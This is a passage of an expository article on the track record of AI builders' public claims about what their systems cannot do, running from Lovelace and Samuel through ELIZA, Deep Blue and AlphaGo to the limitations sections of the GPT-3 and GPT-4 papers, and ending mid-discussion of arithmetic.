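# Track record of builders' claims about what their own AI systems cannot do

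## What counts as a builder's claim that an AI system cannot do something?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often make public statements about what those systems cannot do. For example, a programmer might predict that no machine will ever play chess like a master, or a company might announce that its chatbot merely matches patterns. Forecasters and governments give these statements weight because the speakers seem well placed to know. A *builder* is anyone who made the system, works for the organisation that made it, or makes systems of the same kind. A *denial* is a builder's statement that a system lacks some ability, or that systems of its kind will never have it.

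Aviation supplies an older example. On 5 November 1908 the Aéro-Club de France gave Wilbur Wright its gold medal at a Paris banquet, which is listed in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. In his speech Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers were flying two years later, and Wright said the shock had put him off making predictions altogether. He had made the 1901 prediction from experience. The glider they tested that summer gave about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes swung the wrong way in a turn. Wright knew that machine's failings as well as anyone, but he did not know that the missing lift came from an incorrect coefficient of air pressure, which engineers had relied on for over a century, or that a few months of tests would expose the error.

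The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed a general rule about such claims in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, the rule is that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Clarke illustrated the rule with famous errors, but these cannot show how often such scientists are right.

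"The builder says it can't" covers at least three kinds of statement, but the preceding intuition and its opposite both treat it as one. The opposite intuition, which is at least as natural, is that whoever built a thing ought to know its limits. For example, the engineer who designed a bridge can tell you what load it will bear, while a pedestrian who has crossed it every day for twenty years cannot.

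### Mechanism, present ability and future limits

A *claim about mechanism* states how a system works, for instance that it only matches patterns. A *claim about present ability* states that the current system cannot do a given task. A *claim about future limits* states that its successors, or any system of that kind, will never do the task or will not do it by some date. Wright in 1901 could have said that his wings produced too little lift (mechanism), that his glider could not carry an engine and a pilot (present ability), and that nobody would fly for fifty years (future limits). The first two claims would have been right, and the third would have been wrong by forty-eight years.

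Speakers seldom keep these claims apart. For example, people often say of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, "It only predicts the next word, so it cannot plan." The first half is a claim about mechanism. The second half is about present ability if "it" means one particular model, or about future limits if "it" means everything that produces text this way, and the speaker usually does not say which.

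The fact that a model produces one word at a time does not show that it cannot plan. It describes the model's output and places no limit on what the network computes before each word appears. A network that has to predict the last word of a couplet might well do better if it settled the rhyme early. The inference needs a further premise, that nothing resembling a plan forms along the way, and the word "only" adds that premise without argument. Extending the claim to later models takes another step, since they may differ in size, training or design. Either step may fail even if the original description of the mechanism is accurate.

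### What a language model is, and what its builders know about it

A language model is a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Software splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the model, which calculates a probability for every token that might come next. *Training* sets the parameters by running the model on a huge amount of text, comparing each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusting the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. They train a *reasoning model* to write out long intermediate work before it answers.

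During *use*, the parameters stay fixed. The software picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

Nobody writes the procedure a language model uses to add two numbers or find a rhyme. The model develops it during training. Builders know the network's design, the training text and the objective, but the resulting strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Builders therefore have only part of the authority that a bridge engineer has about a bridge. They know how they trained the model, but they have to experiment to learn what the training produced, much as an outsider with the same access would.

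Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan rhymes in advance, although they had guessed, and set out to show, that it wrote without much forethought and chose a rhyming word only at the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began the second line, the network already contained representations of candidate endings such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, injecting a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

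This is good evidence because when the researchers changed the supposed plan, the line changed too. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method captures a fraction of the computation. Not everyone at the company shared the original guess. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that he would have expected models to think ahead in various contexts.

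How badly the claim "it cannot plan" has failed depends on how planning is defined. *What's the plan?* (2026) requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the network forms an early representation of a later word, and that representation helps produce the word. In backward planning, the intermediate words make the later word more likely to follow. The study found evidence of both in 23 models with published weights, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a similar standard, on the grounds that being able to read a future word from a network's internal state does not show that the network reasoned towards it.

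Other work suggests that models plan only a short way ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), researchers tried to predict models' next eight tokens from their internal state at each point as they worked through problems step by step. For the next two positions, the right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time, and accuracy generally fell after that. The researchers found no sign of a precise overall plan early in the work. Failing to read out a plan is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, since the plan may exist in a form that the readout misses. Still, a model could easily choose the end of a line of verse in advance without having planned a long argument. A denial that models "plan" can be judged only if the person making it specifies which kind of planning they mean.

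### What "lookup" would mean

Another common claim about mechanism is that a system just looks things up. *Lookup* is producing an answer by retrieving a stored case, or a close variant of one, without working it out. A lookup table literally does this. A printed table of sums, for example, contains answers only for the pairs of numbers it lists. A search engine uses an index that links words to documents. It can handle a query nobody has typed before because it ranks documents by how well they match, but it finds only passages that someone has already written.

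A neural network contains parameters that its training text helped to set, not a collection of documents, although a model can reproduce some passages from that text word for word. Calling an answer a lookup must therefore mean that it reproduces a training example or something very close to one, which can be true of only some of a model's answers.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic found an intermediate representation of Texas in the model. Swapping it for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which is evidence that the model had not simply memorised the reply. Addition does rely partly on memory. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total, separately worked out the last digit, and combined the two. It got the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a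 number ending in 5. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000. The claim that the model "only looks things up" is therefore true of one step in the addition, but not of the whole sum.

### How to score a denial

Scoring a claim requires its exact wording and date. In 1908, Wright recalled having said that man would not fly for "fifty years", but his biographers report that he said a thousand, on the way home from the 1901 trials. Both versions rest on memory and may have been embellished in the retelling. Wright was wrong under either version, but omitting "yet" or "reliably" from a claim about what an AI system cannot do can change whether the claim was right. The date also helps identify which system the claim was about, since companies often replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

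The speaker's closeness to the system also matters. The people who designed, trained or tested it are closest. Others in the organisation, including executives and spokespeople, know much of what they know about it second-hand. Researchers who build similar systems elsewhere know that kind of system but may never have worked with this one. Critics who don't build such systems don't count as builders, however well informed they are.

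There must also be a test that could settle the claim, preferably one the speaker would have accepted at the time. If the claim is about present ability, a model may fail the test because the tester elicited the ability poorly. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and extra training that people use to bring out what a model can do. If someone later gets the same model to do the task by prompting it better, the builder's claim was false when made, even if the builder had tried hard to elicit the ability.

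Each part of a compound sentence gets its own verdict.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The description proved accurate, or fair tests found the ability missing in every system and period that the denial covered |
| Held for that system but not for successors | The system in question could not do the task, and a later one of the same kind could |
| Overturned | The system did the task after all, a successor did it despite a denial that covered successors, or the description of the mechanism proved wrong |
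| Open | A test is possible, but nobody has run it, the results conflict, or the deadline has not arrived |
| Untestable | No agreed observation would count for or against the claim |

A single success refutes a claim that an AI system will never do something, but only a mathematical proof can confirm it. Repeated failures leave it open. Any tally of builders' claims has to account for this, or builders who spoke in absolutes will look worse than their judgement was.

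### A mixed case: Google on LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued publicly that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) quotes a statement in which Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel replied that current conversational models were not sentient. Gabriel added that such systems "imitate the types of exchanges found in millions of sentences" and can improvise on any subject, however fanciful.

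The remark about imitation is a claim about how LaMDA works, and it is partly testable. It could mean broadly that LaMDA learned from human writing and produces text in the same manner, which is a fair description of how such models come about. It could also mean, more narrowly, that LaMDA's replies were copies of stored exchanges, which anyone with access to the training text could check by searching for them. Gabriel's own example fits poorly with the narrow reading. Android Central's *Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient* gives a fuller version of his statement, in which he says the models produce text about melting when someone asks what it is like to be an ice cream dinosaur. The training text probably contains few such exchanges to copy.

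The claim about sentience is different because there is no agreed test for sentience in a machine. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Google told Lemoine that there was "lots of evidence against it". But the evaluations Gabriel cited, including eleven reviews under the company's AI principles, measured quality, safety and factual grounding. Their results would not show whether a system feels anything.

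Imitation does not settle the question either, since parrots imitate speech and few people conclude that they feel nothing. But it does weaken Lemoine's evidence, which consisted largely of things LaMDA had written. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic who had no part in building LaMDA, argued at the time that a model that learns from transcripts of human dialogue will imitate people convincingly (Fortune, 2022). Such a model is therefore about as likely to claim an inner life whether or not it has one. The same goes for its statements about its own workings. TechRadar's *Google AI shares our wants and needs* reproduces a passage in which LaMDA wrote that it did not just give responses stored in a database under keywords. That is a fair description of a neural network, but LaMDA's having written it is not evidence that it is true. So the broad claim about imitation held, and the claim about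 sentience is untestable rather than wrong.

Familiarity with the system would not have settled the dispute either, because both sides could claim it. Gabriel pointed out that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA without reaching Lemoine's conclusion. BigDATAwire (2022) reported that two senior figures, vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and head of Responsible Innovation Jen Gennai, had looked at Lemoine's case and disagreed with him. But Lemoine also worked at Google, and he had spent much more time talking to LaMDA than most spokespeople spend with their company's products.

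## How well did builders judge their programs before language models?

For most of the history of AI, people wrote the best-known programs by hand, and a builder could usually say what each part did, which nobody can do for a language model. The older programs are therefore a good test of whether someone who knows how a system works can predict what it, or a later system, will be able to do.

### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

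The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, in the 1830s but never finished building it. A "mill" would do arithmetic on numbers kept in a "store". Punched cards would fix the order of the operations, including loops and choices that depended on earlier results. Ada Lovelace, who worked with Babbage, published notes on the design in 1843. They include a table of the steps for computing the Bernoulli numbers, which appear in formulas for sums of powers.

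In the same note Lovelace wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but it could not anticipate mathematical truths. She was warning against people's tendency to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it in reaction. In another note she suggested that the Engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could process.

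Her description of the mechanism is accurate and fits every digital computer since, but it does not show that a machine which only carries out orders can produce nothing new. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from his instructions. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once.

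Turing also pointed out that Lovelace lacked evidence that a machine could think for itself, which is different from having evidence that none could. The Engine's design was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have done so too, given the right punched cards.

A later computer did find a mathematical truth that people had missed. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. McCune had programmed the rules of inference and the search, but he did not know the proof. If he still counts as its originator, then no machine could ever originate anything, and Lovelace's denial becomes untestable. Her denial holds up well as a practical statement about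 the Engine, which would have taken minutes over a long multiplication and so could not have completed a search like EQP's in anyone's lifetime.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned in the 1950s to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. He later made much the same claim as Lovelace, although his program seems to contradict it.

The program chose each move by generating its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on for several turns, and scoring each resulting position. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would pick the highest score at its own turns and that the opponent would pick the lowest, a method called *minimax*. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move.

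Samuel had the program correct the weights itself. At each turn it scored the current position directly with the formula, then again by looking ahead. The second score was usually more reliable because it accounted for possible later moves. If looking ahead gave 8 where the formula gave 5, the formula had undervalued the position, and the features that counted in the program's favour probably deserved more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these errors and reset the weights to match. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and replaced those that repeatedly proved uninformative. Samuel fixed the importance of having more pieces so that the program had a consistent aim. But he stressed in his 1959 paper that he had not specified the right weights for the other features, or even whether they should be positive or negative.

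Samuel also tried a form of learning that was strictly lookup. The program stored positions with their scores and reused the scores when the positions came up again. This helped in openings and endgames, where positions recur, but did little for the middle of the game, where the adjustable formula was stronger.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". As evidence, he cited checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programs showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy, though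 Wiener conceded that their list of features was rigid and that they finished games clumsily.

Samuel published a refutation in the same journal four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

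Whether Samuel was right depends on what "put in" means. If it means that every step follows from the program and its inputs, he was right, but the same is true of any computer working properly. In that sense, whoever set the rules of checkers also put in perfect play, yet people did not know that perfect play leads to a draw until Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved it by computer in 2007. If "put in" means that the programmer supplied the knowledge that came out, Samuel was wrong about his own program, because he did not know the weights it produced.

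Samuel's point about intentions is stronger. The program pursued one goal, winning at checkers, because Samuel had chosen it. But Wiener's worry applied even to machines with no will of their own. In one of his examples, a factory owner programs his bottle factory for maximum output, and it bankrupts him with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it.

According to Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Wiener believed in 1952 that computers would always be severely limited because of their "spatial inferiority" to the brain. Engineers then shrank the circuits, and computers came to be used mainly for storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought they could not do. Samuel concluded that Wiener "erred in assuming that the difficult was, in fact, impossible", though he did not think Wiener could have foreseen the changes. But he considered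 Wiener's later fears of automation largely unjustified.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked full time on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1950s, when few others did. Translation programs of the period looked up words in a bilingual dictionary and used grammar rules to choose and arrange the results. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that this approach would never lead to fully automatic, high-quality translation.

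Bar-Hillel's proof was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. An English reader knows at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. The grammar is the same either way, so a translator has to know something about the sizes of things to pick the right German word. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do this. He considered giving the computer an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, but dismissed the idea as fantasy because people know an effectively unlimited number of facts and infer new ones as they need them.

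Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his day and what they lacked, but wrong about what later programs would do. He thought programs could get the knowledge they needed only if people wrote it all down in an encyclopedia. Nobody wrote that encyclopedia, yet current language models translate "pen" in his sentence with the word for a playpen, because they picked up enough about boxes and pens from text while learning to predict words.

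Bar-Hillel's general claim is harder to judge than his example, because whether machines now produce "high quality" translation depends on the languages, the kind of text and the human translators used for comparison. But the sentence he offered to demonstrate that the goal was unreachable no longer does so.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. The paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes its procedure in enough detail for a reader to carry it out by hand.

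Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence from left to right, checks each word against a dictionary of keywords and finds "you". It then tries the patterns stored under that keyword, one of which matches any sentence where "you" comes before "me". This pattern splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule attached to the pattern drops the first part and puts "hate" into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure never uses the meaning of "hate", so "It seems that you marmalade me" would produce "What makes you think I marmalade you".

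If no keyword appears, ELIZA prints a generic remark or a phrase it made from an earlier sentence. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user complains about a boyfriend and much later types "Bullies". ELIZA replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making the user come here. The reply seems perceptive, but the program found no keyword in "Bullies" and used a saved phrase.

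Weizenbaum attributed ELIZA's success to its users' assumptions. A psychiatrist who hears about a long boat ride can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant, because the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise credited it with knowledge and reasoning that they had supplied themselves.

Weizenbaum's account of ELIZA was correct. ELIZA is probably the clearest example of a program that only matched patterns, and in its case we can safely infer what it could do from how it worked. It consisted entirely of keyword rules, so anyone can read them and see that they contain no knowledge of boats.

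In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum went much further, arguing that any machine intelligence must remain alien to most human concerns because a machine cannot live a human life. He also argued that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as psychotherapy, however capable the computers became. The rules of his program ELIZA support neither conclusion. The argument about jobs is moral, so no test of ability could refute it, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine is alien to human concerns.

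Weizenbaum also denied that a general solution to understanding language was possible. He argued that people understand each other only within shared contexts, and so have no general solution either. A machine could therefore converse as well as people do without proving him wrong. He also wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer might in principle become, so he is a poor example of a builder who thought machines would never get far.

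### SHRDLU, AM and EURISKO

Terry Winograd finished SHRDLU at MIT around 1970. It handled language far better than ELIZA, but only in conversations about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. The program analysed the grammar of a typed sentence, turned the sentence into a small procedure, and ran the procedure against a record of where everything was. If a user asked it to pick up a red block that had a green one on top, it moved the green one first and could later answer a question about why.

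Winograd came to think this approach would not work. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that a programmer has to decide in advance which objects and properties the program will deal with, whereas the meaning of people's words depends on a shared background that nobody can fully describe. They concluded that no one could program a computer to be intelligent or to understand language.

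The criticism of SHRDLU was sound, since nobody managed to extend its methods from blocks to ordinary conversation. The wider claim about computers in general could be tested with an example Winograd gave in 1972. Officials refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution, and the reader has to work out who "they" are. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences, and by 2019 a language model was getting about nine in ten of them right. No programmer had listed the objects and properties for that model, so its success doesn't weaken the criticism of SHRDLU's design. It does count heavily against the wider claim, unless understanding requires more than using language correctly. Winograd and Flores thought it did, because they held that speaking meant taking on commitments and that a computer could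 not commit itself to anything.

AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, made up mathematical concepts and looked for interesting facts about them. It started with roughly a hundred ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its successor, EURISKO, also applied similar methods to its own rules of thumb. In 1981 EURISKO helped Lenat design the fleet he used to win a national space war game tournament. Lenat, who had regularly weeded out EURISKO's bad ideas, gave himself about 60% of the credit.

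In "Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work" (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown of Xerox traced AM's success largely to Lisp, the programming language in which Lenat had written its concepts. AM made new concepts by slightly changing the code of old ones. For example, the Lisp code that tests whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then applies the same test to the rest. Without the comparison of first items, the code tests whether the lists have the same length, which leads easily to the idea of number. Many concepts in elementary mathematics take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often produced another. As the concepts grew more complicated, their code grew longer, most changes produced useless results, and AM ran out of discoveries.

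This is the best-judged denial from the period. It explains AM's failures as well as its successes, and Lenat and Brown did not claim that computers could never discover mathematics. If anything, "appear" in their title is a little harsh, because AM did reach those concepts, even if Lisp made them easy to reach. But a builder's description of a program is not always reliable, even when the program is handwritten. Also in 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of AM did not match what the program did.

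### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used minimax as Samuel's program had, but examined about 200 million positions a second. It typically looked 12 half-moves ahead, and further in selected lines. Searching every sequence that long would have required scoring about 10^19 positions. Chess programs skip most of these by abandoning a move once another is clearly better, which cuts the number to about 4 billion. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the machine's predecessor, gave these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). He thought Deep Blue probably evaluated any single position no better than a middling amateur would.

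The builders of the chess machine Deep Thought never claimed much for its intellect. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) wrote in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that it "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing". The remark about learning seems inconsistent with the rest of their article, which describes how their software automatically set the weights in the scoring formula by fitting them to 900 games between masters. Unlike Samuel's program, Deep Thought did not learn from the games it played, but it had certainly learned from the masters' games beforehand.

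Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, said "This chess project is not AI" in an interview that Horgan published in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996). Tan argued that people call a problem AI only until they understand it well enough to reduce it to computation. On its website, IBM also answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used AI. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that IBM had confused AI with the imitation of human thought, and that searching ahead with a scoring formula is among AI's oldest techniques. IBM preferred to credit "expert systems", citing the machine's book of openings, but Korf pointed out that this book was simply a table of memorised moves, useful only at the start of a game.

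No match result could settle whether Deep Blue was "AI" or could think. Murray Campbell, another of its builders, told Horgan that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers can think. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* calls the machine "a little bit" intelligent because it knew a great deal about a very narrow area. That description is sensible but equally hard to test.

Other statements in the interview are testable. Campbell said people were so far ahead of computers at the board game Go that the contest was not interesting. The programmer Joseph Hoane said attempts to mimic human judgement in chess had failed miserably and that nobody knew how to do it. Both were right in 1996, and neither said these limits would last.

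Tan also said that without the team's parallel processor, in which many chips worked at once, "you cannot do it". That turned out to be false. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) adapted Stockfish, the strongest current chess program, to run on an ordinary 1996 desktop computer with a single 200 MHz processor. He estimates its rating at about 3300, compared with just under 2800 for Kasparov and 2700 for Deep Blue. He extrapolated the figure for slow games from faster ones, but the margin is large. A modern program on the old machine also beat a 1996 program on modern hardware in a 100-game match, winning 78 games, drawing 17 and losing 5.

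Tan treated a limit of the methods IBM's team knew as a limit of the hardware. In fairness, the team may well have needed its special chips to win with those methods, and nobody in 1996 could have written Stockfish, which scores positions with a neural network that its developers trained on far faster computers.

### Go and AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has roughly 250 choices at each move, compared with about 38 in chess. Unfinished positions are hard to score because counting the stones does not show which ones the opponent can still capture. In 1997 David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search worthless for the game and said that a program would have to play smart like a person.

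Hsu took the opposite view in IEEE Spectrum in 2007. The best programs still lost to good human players, but he forecast that within ten years someone could build a machine that played Go at the level of a world champion, using essentially Deep Blue's method. He thought better pruning would keep the number of move sequences manageable. He also expected the machine to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, because faster chips, the use of several hundred of them together, and a decade of further progress would each multiply the speed by at least a hundred.

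AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals, by four games to one in March 2016. The win came a year before Hsu's deadline, but he was wrong about the method. AlphaGo's search used Monte Carlo techniques, which judge a move by playing out many partly random games from it, and Hsu had expected these to contribute little to a champion machine.

The French programmer Rémi Coulom had introduced that search, called Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006. In 2014 his program Crazy Stone beat a professional after starting with an advantage of four stones. Coulom guessed that a program might need another ten years to win without a head start, though he added that he did not like to make predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional on even terms in October 2015. Coulom probably understood computer Go as well as anyone, and AlphaGo still used his search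 method. But he lacked a good way to judge moves and positions, which DeepMind got from neural networks that had recently succeeded at recognising images.

Many others seem to have expected a similar wait. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that experts had predicted at least another ten years. Google had a strong incentive to stress how surprising its success was, but Coulom's guess shows that some builders did hold this view.

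*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how AlphaGo's parts worked together. DeepMind trained one network on about 30 million moves by strong human players to estimate how likely such a player was to make each possible move. This is close to what Hoane had said nobody knew how to do in chess. On its own, the network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an existing Go program. A version that improved by playing against earlier copies of itself won 85%. DeepMind then used another 30 million games of self-play to train a second network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used the network trained on human moves to find moves to consider, looked ahead from them, and scored the resulting positions partly with the second network and partly by quickly playing games out to the end.

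In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, almost all of whom said no human would play it. The network trained on human games estimated the chance that a person would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, but after this move he called the program creative. In a documentary about the match, one of DeepMind's engineers described AlphaGo as "just some computer program" and said it was very simple.

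Dean, who teaches a course on this kind of learning at Cornell University, largely agrees with the engineer, arguing that AlphaGo combined known methods on a very large scale. But the simplicity of the design is weak evidence about the quality of the play. If AlphaGo had merely retrieved what strong players usually do, it would almost never have chosen move 37. Its search favoured the move even though the record of human play counted against it. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from self-play, which is hard to reconcile with any strong reading of Samuel's "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Unlike the engineer, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, calls the move creative, as Lee did (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*).

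A dash in the table means the builder made no clear claim of that kind. Claims about mechanism were much more accurate than claims about future limits, but the cases are all famous ones, and cautious denials that came true rarely become famous.

| Builder and subject | Mechanism | Present ability | Future limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace on the Analytical Engine | Held | Held for that system but not for successors | — |
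| Wiener on computers, 1952 | — | — | Overturned |
| Samuel on his checkers program | Held for its steps and its goal; overturned for what it learned | — | — |
| Bar-Hillel on translation | Held | Held for those systems but not for successors | Overturned for his example; open for quality in general |
| Weizenbaum on ELIZA and computers | Held | Held for that system but not for successors | Untestable |
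| Winograd on SHRDLU and computers | Held | Held for that system but not for successors | Overturned for using language; untestable for commitment |
| Lenat and Brown on AM | Held | Held | — |
| IBM's team on chess and Go | Mostly held; "not AI" is untestable | Held for those systems but not for successors | Overturned on the need for parallel hardware |
| Hsu on Monte Carlo methods in Go | — | — | Overturned |
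| Coulom on Go without a head start | — | Held for that system but not for successors | Overturned, though he offered only a guess |
| DeepMind's engineer on AlphaGo | Held | — | — |

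## What became of the limits that developers listed in their own papers?

Papers that introduce an AI system usually include a section on its limitations. These sections are a fairer sample of builders' claims than famous remarks, because people tend to quote a remark about what machines cannot do after a machine has done it. In a limitations section, developers list the weaknesses they have noticed, before anyone knows which will last. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, credits the release of GPT-4 with setting a precedent for publishing benchmark scores, safety findings and plain statements of limitations together.

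The sample is still biased. A company is harder to blame for an error it warned customers about, so authors have a reason to list weaknesses freely. They also mostly describe their current model, so limitations sections contain many claims about present ability and few about future limits.

The claims in this section come from four well-known documents. OpenAI wrote two of them about its own models: *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Microsoft researchers wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) after getting early access to GPT-4, which they had not trained. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which came mainly from Google DeepMind, tested models made by OpenAI and Meta.

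### Everyday physics and the meanings of words

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the researchers had "noticed informally" that the model struggled with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" The paper gave no score for such questions, and GPT-3 did well on PIQA, a published test of everyday physical knowledge. The paper suggested that one cause might be that a model trained only on text has no experience of video or of handling real objects.

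Later models largely overcame this weakness. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, compared with 85.5% for GPT-3.5. SimpleBench, a harder test, has over 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. In mid-2026 its website listed scores of 83.7% for people and 81.9% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, with the conclusion that models could not always answer basic questions "just yet". By September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% on the leaderboard, according to Tabbit (2026). The human score comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each, so people and the model are best treated as level. These results may not hold in every language. *Global PIQA* (2025), which tests everyday reasoning in 141 language varieties, found that the large commercial models did well on average but worse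 in some languages.

By then developers had also made models larger, trained them on human feedback, taught them to reason at length and added images, so the scores cannot show how much the lack of physical experience had mattered.

GPT-3 also did badly on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. It scored 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and rewording the question did not help. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested that this may be because the model reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence without knowing what the second one says. The paper proposed building a model of similar size that could read in both directions.

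Reading in both directions turned out to be unnecessary for beating chance on the task. In 2022 Google's PaLM, which reads from left to right as GPT-3 does, scored clearly above chance once it had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) cites this result as evidence that larger models can gain abilities unexpectedly, and calls tasks that models cannot currently do "prime candidates for future emergence". Reading direction may still have mattered, because BERT-Large, a far smaller model that reads in both directions, scored 69.6% after training on the task. GPT-3's developers were right about what it could not do, but whether they were right about the reason is still unsettled.

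### Arithmetic

GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition problem correctly, 80% of three-digit ones, about 25% of four-digit ones and about 9% of five-digit ones. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, called this "reasonable proficiency" and did not list arithmetic among the model's limitations.

"Sparks" listed arithmetic as a weakness of GPT-4. The Microsoft researchers asked the model to evaluate expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 immediately. It was right 58% of the time with single-digit numbers and never with numbers between 99 and 199. They attributed the errors to a very short working memory, since a model that answers immediately must finish all the intermediate calculations before it writes anything. Asking it to write out the steps removed most of the errors, so the weakness was in answering immediately.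 *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), by an outside critic, also reported that GPT-4 could not reliably add or multiply.

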